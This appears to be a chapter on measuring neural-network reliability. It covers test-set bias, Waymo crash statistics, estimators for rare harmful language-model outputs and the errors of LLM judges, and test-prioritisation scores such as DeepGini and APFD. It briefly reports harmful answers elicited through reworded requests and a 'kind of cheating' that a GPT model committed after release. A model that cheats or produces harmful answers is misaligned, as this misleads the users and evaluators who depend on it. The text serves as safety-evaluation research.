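N is the number of images that could occur, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of the network's correctness, which is at most 1/4. ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the network gets it right. If ρ is 0.1 and the test set contains half of all possible images, the mean squared error is at most 0.0025, so the accuracy estimate is typically off by up to five percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would do as well. The paper concludes that if there are 10²⁰ possible images, a tester with this correlation would need 5 × 10¹⁹ of them to match that random sample.

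That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small test set can't have a correlation of 0.1. By a limit that Goldman and Tsotsos quote, ρ² is at most about n/(N − n), so for a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ can't exceed one ten-millionth. The error in the estimate depends on how much easier the collected images are than those in use. If the network is right on 95% of the collected images and 92% of those in use, the estimate is off by three percentage points, no matter how many images are possible.

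Their underlying objection still holds after this correction. Collecting another million images in the same way would not remove the three-point error, and nobody could detect it from the test set.

The best reply is to sample the inputs that the network receives in use. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, if X-rays don't change much from year to year. Testers don't have to list every possible X-ray, and the 2,995 tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000 are enough whether there are a million possible images or 10²⁰. But the result applies only to that hospital, and a new scanner could invalidate it. The objection is therefore strong when the test images were gathered from the internet, but much weaker when they come from a log of real inputs.

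Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a network reaches its decisions instead. This might expose a network that recognises ships by the water around them, but it wouldn't measure how often the network fails.

### Waymo's record on the road

Driverless cars produce large records of real use. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The Waymo rate is based on about 180 crashes, so allowing only for chance, the true rate could be between about 0.58 and 0.78.

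The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently examined an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 driverless crashes, over about 50 million miles, that a person would typically have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The researchers had to judge from the crash reports which incidents a person would have reported. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

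Even this much driving can be too little for rarer events. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Dividing 3 by 8.6 gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there, so the data don't yet show that the cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash give a bound of 0.04, well below the human rate of 0.15.

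These figures apply only to the roads and weather in the log. The human comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. A system can have a low crash rate on city streets and a serious weakness on freeways, because the two have different operational profiles.

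The record also describes a whole vehicle, so the crash rate doesn't show how often any one network fails. A network may misread a sign many times without a crash, because another sensor catches the mistake or the road happens to be empty. A crash can also happen when every network in the car is right, for instance if another driver hits it from behind. A tester therefore can't use the crash rate to predict how the same network would do in a different car.

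Software updates add another difficulty, because the earlier miles tested an earlier version. There is some reason to expect a new version to perform similarly. Waymo measured a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections after 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%, and the reduction was still 96% after 271.3 million. But one faulty update could end that pattern. If the earlier miles didn't count, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it beats the human rate of 0.21 per million. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether each release is safe enough before putting it on the road, and uses the crash figures only as a check afterwards.

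## How can very rare failures be measured in language models?

Suppose a language model gives an unacceptable answer once in a million uses. A tester who checks 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing one, but a billion uses will produce about 1,000. By the binomial bound from the previous section, a tester would need about 3 million answers without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Several newer methods need far fewer answers. They are most convincing when a simple program can recognise the failure, because if another language model has to judge the answers, its mistakes can easily outnumber the failures.

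### Risky prompts and unlucky answers

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they compute. The same prompt can therefore get a safe answer 9,999 times and an unsafe one the next time. If p(x) is the probability that prompt x produces a failure, and D is the operational profile, then:

failure rate = average of p(x) over prompts x drawn from D

Two models that both fail once in 1,000 uses can need different tests. Model A always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Model B can fail on any prompt, and does so in one of every 1,000 answers. Sampling a single prompt 10,000 times would produce about ten failures from B but almost certainly none from A. Trying 10,000 prompts and always taking the most likely answer would reveal A's failures but none of B's.

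Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

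Most of the methods below estimate p(x) for one fixed prompt, but the failure rate in use can be very different. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times in ordinary ways. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's risk at about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If only one user in 1,000 chose that rewording and everyone else used the original, the average risk would be about 200 times the risk with the original wording.

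### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate p(x) for a modest number of prompts and forecast how risky the worst prompt will be among many more. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values, suggests that for large n:

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

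Jones and colleagues fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest prompts and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters. The next two tenfold increases give 2.25 and 1.69, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about 2% of the time.

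They tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with requests for dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the highest risk they found. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

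Most of these experiments used the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated directly from the token probabilities, but a real failure can be worded in many ways. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a telltale keyword as a failure. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, though these failures were common enough to find with 100 to 500 answers per prompt.

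The same forecasts can be used to add up many small risks. If each of n prompts gets one answer, then:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws answers from a second version of the model, which fails much more often, and corrects for the difference. If answer y has probability p(y) under the real model and q(y) under the second version, then k answers give:

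estimate = (1/k) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the answers that fail

Suppose the real model fails on 1 in 10,000 answers and the second version fails on 1 in 10. About 50 of 500 answers from the second version will fail, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers came from the real model instead, they would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

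The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the second version rarely produces some kind of failure. Suppose the real model has another kind of failure, also with a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the second version produces it only once in 100,000 answers. A batch of 500 answers will almost always miss it, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. If the failure does appear once, its weight of 10 adds 10/500 = 2% to the estimate, which is then about 100 times too high.

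Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against direct counts from 10,000 answers per request. Their method matched these counts with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But at that rate, 10,000 answers contain only about one failure, and a count of one is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800, at 95% confidence. The comparison also left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it can't show whether the method overestimates the rarest risks.

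Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) had better reference values in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* because they chose events whose probabilities they could estimate independently, such as whether a particular token appears. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, they used 128 samples per estimate, after training the second version of the model. On average, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the reference value. That is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

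### Splitting and weighted ensembles

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps:

P(failure) = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level)

Six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being passed, have a combined probability of one in a million. With 1,000 samples per step, about 100 pass each time, and the program copies and varies those to make 1,000 again. The procedure uses about 6,000 samples, plus the work of varying them.

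Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the most likely one to come next, so the randomness here comes from the inputs. Their reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, giving its reference value a relative standard error of 48%. Across tokens, the errors of the methods they compared had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Their program varies activations instead of text, and some of those activations may not match any real input.

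Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the real model throughout but spend more of the budget on unfinished answers that look closer to failure. The program starts N answers with a weight of 1/N each. At intervals it groups them by how likely they seem to fail, copies answers in small groups, drops some from large groups, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. At the end:

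estimate = sum of the weights of the answers that fail

Suppose a model has written the first sentence of 100 answers, and 98 look ordinary while two look risky. The program resizes both groups to 50 answers, so each risky answer now has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five risky answers and no ordinary ones fail, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. But all 50 risky answers come from the same two beginnings, so another run could give a very different estimate.

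Liu and colleagues measured how often one prompt led TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, to produce a toxic story. About a million direct samples produced 13 toxic stories, a rate of 1.24 in 100,000. For the best versions of the method, the average of 40 estimates, each from 14,336 samples, was within 1% to 4% of that rate. But 13 failures are too few to confirm agreement this close, because the standard error of the directly sampled rate is 28%. Single estimates varied by more than the rate itself, and by the paper's calculation, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

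Another test used Llama-3.1-8B and failures with rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. Averages of five estimates, each from 1,024 samples, were off by 14% to 26%. Direct sampling with the same total number of samples would typically be off by 7% to 28%, so this test shows little benefit.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another story experiment, a broader definition raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Liu and colleagues reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. The weighted ensembles guided by the model's activations gave estimates within about 2% of it, while two methods that steer sampling towards the original kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

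### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure a failure where it is common and extrapolate back to where it is rare. They use a family of versions of one model, controlled by a number α. In their main example, α = −1 is the model after safety training, α = 0 is the model before it, and higher values make the failure more common. ALE first uses unlabelled outputs to choose a value α* at which failures should be common, but not so common that the rate is levelling off. It then labels 1,024 outputs there and calculates two things: the failure rate P* and the slope s, which is how fast the logarithm of the rate rises with α. The token probabilities of the failing outputs give the slope, so the method doesn't need a second labelled batch. The estimate for another version β is:

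rate at β = P* × exp(s × (β − α*))

In this example, the model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes, and it fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the rate for the safety-trained model would be 0.121 × exp(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. With a slope of 1.3, the rate would be three times as high, so a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate over this distance.

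Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on Qwen3-8B with 41 target rates, the lowest a few in 100,000. Each reference rate came from directly counting at least five failures. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the reference for 37 of the 41 targets, with a typical error of a factor of about 1.4. Its worst estimates on longer pieces of code were too low by a factor of eight and too high by a factor of five. Importance sampling on the same batches did worse when the amplified model rarely produced the relevant kind of failure, with one estimate too low by a factor of 77 and another too high by a factor of 11. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one model and short coding tasks. To use ALE, a tester also needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model.

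### Guaranteed bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on p(x) in place of a best guess. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a search finds distinct failing answers y₁ to yₘ, then:

p(x) ≥ P(y₁) + P(y₂) + … + P(yₘ)

Suppose the first three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0.05, and any answer that starts with them counts as a failure. Then p(x) is at least the product of these probabilities, which is one in a million.

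The upper bound is the binomial bound again, applied to ordinary samples. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower and upper bounds for Llama-3.2-3B on one prompt were about 4 in 10 million and 5.2%. For Phi-4 on a similar prompt they were 2 in 100 trillion and 26%, because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about a dozen complete answers. The lower bound can prove that a model fails too often, but showing that it is safe enough requires a low upper bound. Nazeri and colleagues had no reference values for the true failure rates, so it isn't clear how far below them the lower bounds are. The guarantee also depends on the definition of a failure, which in the two main experiments was any answer containing a word from a short list.

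### Scoring the estimates

An underestimate can lead a company to release a dangerous model, while an overestimate may cause a delay or waste an auditor's time. Common measures of error ignore this difference or get it backwards. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss function, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, that lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate q and an estimate p:

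loss = q^(a − 2) × ∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−a) dt, with t running from q to p

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With a = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate cost about the same, and with a higher value, the underestimate costs more. If the true rate is one in a million and ε is one in 100 million, the losses are:

| Estimate | Squared error (× 10⁻¹²) | Squared error of the base-10 logarithm | SPB loss, a = 1.5 | SPB loss, a = 2 |
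|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 81 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 in a million | 0.81 | 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite | 16.4 | 95.4 |

A tenfold overestimate has 81 times the squared error of an estimate of zero, so a method could score well under squared error by never finding a failure. The choice of loss also changed the ranking in Parulekar and Liu's experiments. With the loss parameter a set to 1.5, splitting beat the strongest competing method on two of the three models and tied on the third. With a = 2, the competing method did better because it tended to overestimate. Testers should therefore decide how heavily to penalize overestimates and underestimates before they compare methods.

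### When the judge makes more mistakes than the model

Most harmful answers have no fixed wording, so testers usually have another language model judge them. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The standard formula, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies to such judges, is:

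reported rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

A judge with r = 90% and f = 0.1% sounds good, but it can't measure rare failures:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged answers that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.101% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.100% | 99.9% |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the second row as a warning for content moderation. In principle a tester can correct the figure by solving the formula for θ:

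θ = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates r and f from answers that people have labelled. This works for common failures, but to measure a rate of one in a million, the tester has to know f with an error smaller than one in a million. Just showing that f is below one in a million would require people to check about 3 million acceptable answers, so using a judge doesn't remove the need for large-scale human checking.

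A tester can also adjust the limit instead of the estimate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With the same judge, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 answers becomes a limit of 0.109% on the reported failure rate. A perfect model would have a reported rate of 0.1%, and distinguishing the two takes hundreds of thousands of answers even if r and f are known exactly.

Judges also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, but the true rate can't be known from that result unless people check the conversations too.

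The rare-event methods don't remove the judge's errors, because they estimate how often the judge flags an answer. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their estimates and their direct counts, so the two could agree even if the judge was wrong. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 acceptable answers, 63% of harmless prompts would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B, where it flagged only 17.9% of requests, but the 74% it flagged for Llama-3.1-8B could include many false alarms.

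When only 50 answers are flagged, people can read them all and remove the false alarms, but they won't find the failures that the judge missed. Yang et al. and Reichherzer et al. largely avoided both kinds of error by choosing failures that a program could check.

### When users' prompts change

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but real prompts change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied 192 real shifts between periods, user groups and regions, and found that models followed instructions less well as prompts moved away from the models' training data. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) recommends treating old test results as a time series to extrapolate, since models do best on text from periods close to their training data.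 In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the error in rare-event forecasts for a small model rose in nine of ten runs when the test prompts and later prompts were of different kinds.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations. They used the share of unacceptable replies as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 in 100,000 for a kind of cheating that occurred 35.2 times in 100,000, 21 times as often. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the rates hadn't changed since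 the previous model, though they did better for rates that had changed by at least half.

Williams and colleagues then separated the effect of new prompts from that of an imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, changes in users' conversations would have caused an error of a factor of at most about 2.5. That is reassuring for ordinary use over a few months, but it is little evidence about attackers, who adapt their prompts to each new model. The same automated judge scored the replies before and after release, so its errors could affect both rates without showing up in the comparison. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, which is still 30 times the one-in-a-million rate.

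## How is the efficiency of testing measured?

Testing a network takes computing time to create and run new inputs, and people's time to label them. Labelling can take far longer than running the tests. A person who labels an image every five seconds needs about 14 hours for the 10,000 MNIST test images, which a small network classifies in a second or so. With language models, running the tests can also take a lot of computing time. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests, or more than three million answers per model.

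### Creating new tests

Sun and colleagues measured how long it takes to create tests for three of their small digit networks. To cover a pair of neurons, their program uses linear programming, a standard way to find the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. On a laptop, one call to the solver took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on average. Calls took longer for pairs deeper in the network, because each call has to include the equations of all the earlier layers.

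One of these networks has 22,852 pairs of neurons between its hidden layers. At the reported speeds, one call per pair would take about four and a half hours. Keeping only the ten largest weights into each neuron reduces the number of pairs to 3,020 and the time to about 36 minutes. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same, but coverage is measured only over the remaining pairs, so the faster version leaves most of the original pairs unexamined.

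The same figures give a rough computing time per failure. The search covered 86.7% of this network's pairs, and 5.8% of the resulting tests were adversarial examples, so each adversarial example took about 14 seconds to find. Identifying these failures requires no new labels. It is hard to tell whether 14 seconds is good without the same figure for an attack that ignores coverage.

### Which inputs to label first

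Many testers already have more inputs than they can label, such as photographs that a product has collected in use. Test prioritisation orders these inputs so that people label the likeliest failures first. A popular method, DeepGini, uses only the probabilities p₁ to pₖ that the network gives to the k classes:

Gini score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is about 0.04. The tester labels the first image before the second. (DeepGD uses the same score for its uncertainty half.)

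Other equally simple scores include 1 minus the highest probability and 1 minus the gap between the two highest. The scores can rank images differently. For example, one image might have class probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and another 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The Gini score ranks the first image higher, by 0.62 to 0.5, but the gap score ranks the second higher, by 1 to 0.8, because its two leading classes are tied. The score based on the highest probability is 0.5 for both.

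The usual measure of an ordering is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. For n tests, of which m fail, at positions r₁ to rₘ in the order:

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

With ten tests and failures at positions 1, 2 and 5, the APFD is 1 − 8/30 + 1/20 = 0.783. The best order puts the failures at positions 1, 2 and 3 and scores 0.85, while the worst puts them at 8, 9 and 10 and scores 0.15. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

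Despite its name, Average Percentage of Faults Detected (APFD) counts failures rather than faults. A test order that starts with a hundred misclassified images of sevens with a crossbar would score high, even though one fault may have caused them all.

The highest possible APFD also depends on how often the network fails. It equals 1 minus half the share of tests that fail, so it is 0.995 if 1% fail and 0.70 if 60% fail. APFD may therefore be lower on one dataset than on another only because a larger share of the first dataset's tests fail.

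APFD takes account of the whole order, including inputs that nobody will ever label. For a tester with a fixed budget, test relative coverage is more useful:

test relative coverage = failures found / min(labels available, failures in the whole set)

In the ten-test example, labeling three tests reveals two of the three failures, for a score of 67%, and labeling five reveals all three. The measure has the same form as DeepGD's fault detection rate, but counts failures instead of clusters. The word "coverage" here does not refer to a network's neurons.

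### Simple scores against coverage and surprise

Feng and colleagues, who introduced DeepGini in 2020, found that it ordered tests better than coverage or surprise adequacy. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, repeated the comparison with new code and 38 alternatives to DeepGini. They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks so that one lucky training run could not determine the result. Three tasks used image collections, and the fourth was to judge whether a film review is positive.

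Weiss and Tonella also changed the harder test sets, because they consider the adversarial examples that Feng and colleagues had added unfair to the other methods. Many attacks stop as soon as the wrong class overtakes the right one, which leaves their probabilities close together, and the Gini score detects this closeness. Weiss and Tonella instead added inputs with more ordinary damage, such as blurred images, or reviews with typing errors and wrong autocompletions.

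The table gives the average APFD in percent, first on the ordinary test set and then with the damaged inputs added:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini score | 98.2, 87.8 | 70.9, 68.9 | 73.5, 68.9 | 1 s |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 98.2, 88.1 | 70.8, 68.8 | 73.5, 68.9 | 1 s |
| Surprise, distance version | 92.5, 69.7 | 61.2, 57.9 | 66.2, 65.2 | 1,060 s |
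| Strong neuron activation coverage | 51.6, 69.5 | 50.4, 50.0 | 51.3, 50.0 | 43 s |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 43.8, 48.7 | 48.9, 46.7 | 26.6, 30.8 | 17 s |

In the two coverage rows, the program always picks the test that covers the most new items. On most of these test sets, the resulting order is no better than a random one.

The Gini score beats coverage and surprise, as Feng and colleagues had found, but so does the highest probability alone, which every classifier already computes. The two scores give identical results on the film reviews because, with only two classes, both depend on a single number and rank the reviews in the same order.

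Neuron coverage did badly on the reviews because it was related to failure in the opposite direction from the one its users assume. Reversing an order turns an APFD of x into 1 − x, so a tester who started with the reviews that added the least coverage would have scored 73.4%, almost the same as the Gini score. A tester who has no labels yet can't know whether to start with the inputs that add the most coverage or the least.

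Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate score, did help in some cases. It runs the network many times, here 200, with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and checks how often the answers agree. With damaged inputs, it reached 90.6% on digits, about three points above the Gini score. But it took 221 seconds instead of one second, and it reached only 60.4% on ordinary reviews.

The best order for finding failures isn't always the best for choosing retraining data. On corrupted film reviews, retraining worked clearly better with inputs chosen by distance-based surprise than with those chosen by DeepGini. On the image tasks, DeepGini nearly always beat the coverage and surprise methods from the original comparison, though sometimes narrowly.

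### Inputs that mislead the uncertainty scores

Uncertainty is an imperfect sign of failure. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) found that its uncertainty measures correlated with misclassification at about 0.4 on real data. The correlation rose to about 0.6 when the data included adversarial examples, which suggests that such examples make these measures look more effective than they are on real data.

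*Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines the conditions under which 11 selection methods fail. One is random choice, eight are for finding failures, and two are for estimating accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), describes the experiments in detail. The experiments used ten networks for digits, house numbers, small photographs or traffic signs, and a budget of 10% of the test images.

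They changed the contrast or brightness of images, or added blur or noise, until the network either barely classified them correctly or misclassified them with high confidence, usually above 0.95. On most of the datasets, "barely" meant that the top class had a probability of at most 0.5 and led the next by no more than 0.01. They then added as many images of one kind to the test set as the tester could label.

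With the right-but-uncertain images added, average test relative coverage fell as follows:

| Method | Ordinary test set | With right-but-uncertain images |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest top probability first | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Gini score | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| ATS, which looks for varied patterns of failure | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Surprise, distance version | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| PRIMA, which alters inputs and networks and checks for changed answers | 0.55 | 0.30 |
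| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The first row shows the 86.85% drop, which is the largest according to the abstract. At 0.09, ordering by top probability was worse than choosing at random.

Such a collapse was almost unavoidable. If a tester can label 1,000 images and someone adds 1,000 on which the network is as unsure as it can be, a method that picks the least certain images will choose nearly all of its images from those. The experiment shows how badly the methods can do, but their usual performance is unknown because nobody knows how common such images are in real collections. ATS and PRIMA, which use more than uncertainty alone, did better.

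Images that the model misclassified with high confidence had the opposite effect. Selecting by Gini score or top probability found practically none of them, while random selection found about 9%. Hu and colleagues report that test relative coverage fell by 39.8% on average, but this figure is unreliable because their two results tables give different starting scores for two of the methods. One of these, TestRank, starts at 0.25 in one table and 0.76 in the other. It scored 0.30 with the confident failures added, so it either improved slightly or lost more than half its score. Selection by Gini score starts at 0.69 in both tables and fell to 0.45.

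When the candidate images included some that were classified correctly but with low confidence, 55 of 80 networks became less accurate after retraining on the selected images. Images that were misclassified with high confidence did less harm. When the candidates included those instead, 70 of the 80 networks still improved, though usually by less than with ordinary test images alone.

On one network with 100 classes, MCP did little better than random choice, even though no images had been altered. Its test relative coverage was 0.15, against 0.14 for random choice and 0.65 for choosing the inputs with the lowest top probability. MCP tries to spread its choices evenly over the borders between classes, and it counts the border between cats and dogs twice, once with each class as the more probable one. Ten classes have 90 borders, but 100 classes have 9,900, far more than the 1,000 labels available.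 Testers should therefore be wary of results from datasets with only ten classes.

### Combining ambiguity and atypicality

Confident failures call for a second signal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, propose one. Their method, DuFP, doesn't use the network's probabilities. It takes the activations in the last layer before the output and compares them with those of the training examples in each class. If a class has many training examples close by, its density there is high. From these densities the program computes two scores for each input x:

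ambiguity = (probability of the strongest rival class) / (probability of the predicted class)

atypicality = 1 / (density of the predicted class at x)

The probabilities in the first formula come from the densities and the size of each class in the training data. An input halfway between cats and dogs has high ambiguity. An input far from every training example has high atypicality, even if it is much closer to cats than to any other class.

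The program takes the logarithm of each score and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 over the test set. It then orders the inputs by:

priority = (1 − λ) × ambiguity + λ × atypicality

Li and colleagues set λ, the weight on atypicality, to 0.2 for most datasets. An input with an ambiguity of 0.9 and an atypicality of 0.2 then scores 0.76. Two inputs with an ambiguity of 0.3 score 0.42 and 0.28 if their atypicalities are 0.9 and 0.2, so atypicality separates inputs that ambiguity alone would rank equally. In their experiments, a mixture of the two generally performed best, and most of the benefit came from ambiguity.

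The evaluation covered four image and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a damaged and an adversarial version. The method had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. On average, it scored 5.9% higher than DeepGini. Calculated from the reported results, the average gain was 2.8% on ordinary data, 2.1% on damaged data and 12.7% on adversarial data. Nearly all of the adversarial gain came from three datasets of small images.

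DeepGini scored only about 50% on those three adversarial sets, although Feng and colleagues had reported more than 98% with adversarial examples. One likely reason is that several attacks Li and colleagues used can push an image well past the border between classes, which produces confident mistakes. The sets probably also contain so many failures that no order could achieve a very high APFD. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on altered data to the network's weaker ability to handle such inputs, but the lower maximum APFD must account for part of the drop.

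Neuron coverage unexpectedly had the highest score on adversarial house numbers, at 69.4% against 65.8% for DuFP. It had also scored well above random on the ordinary house numbers, so the result may have as much to do with the network as with the attacks.

DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes to order a test set, while the Gini score took less than a tenth of a second. This difference is small compared with the time needed for labelling. DuFP's slowest run ordered 70,000 encyclopedia entries, which would take 97 hours to label at five seconds each. Ordering by multisection coverage can take longer than labelling. It took more than 100 hours to order 26,032 house numbers by the new sections they covered, while a person could label them all in about 36 hours at the same rate.

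*MetaSel* (2025) presents a method for selecting test inputs for fine-tuned networks, which are existing networks that a company has trained further on its own data. It compares the method with ten others on 68 such networks. The method's test relative coverage was on average 28% to 56% higher than that of the methods that most often came second. The advantage was clearest when the tester could label only a few inputs.

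### Estimating accuracy from tests chosen to fail

A tester who labels the most suspicious inputs first will find many failures, but the share of labeled inputs that fail is a poor estimate of the network's failure rate. Suppose a company has 10,000 inputs collected from use, and the network is uncertain about 1,000 of them and confident about the other 9,000. Testers label 100 randomly chosen inputs from each group and find 30 failures among the uncertain inputs and one among the confident ones.

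The raw failure rate is 31/200, or 15.5%. But the uncertain inputs make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the collection, so each group has to count according to its real size:

failure rate = (1,000 × 0.30 + 9,000 × 0.01) / 10,000 = 3.9%

Importance sampling makes the same kind of correction for a language model's answers.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point. A plain random sample of 200 inputs would cost the same, but its standard error would be about 1.4 points and it would contain about eight failures instead of 31. Random sampling would need about 370 labels to match the weighted estimate's precision.

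However, the estimate depends heavily on the single confident failure. It would be 3.0% without that failure and 4.8% with a second one. If the testers had labelled 190 uncertain inputs and only ten confident ones, each confident failure would have added nine percentage points. A method that concentrates too much on likely failures can therefore produce estimates that are far off.

### CES and DeepEST

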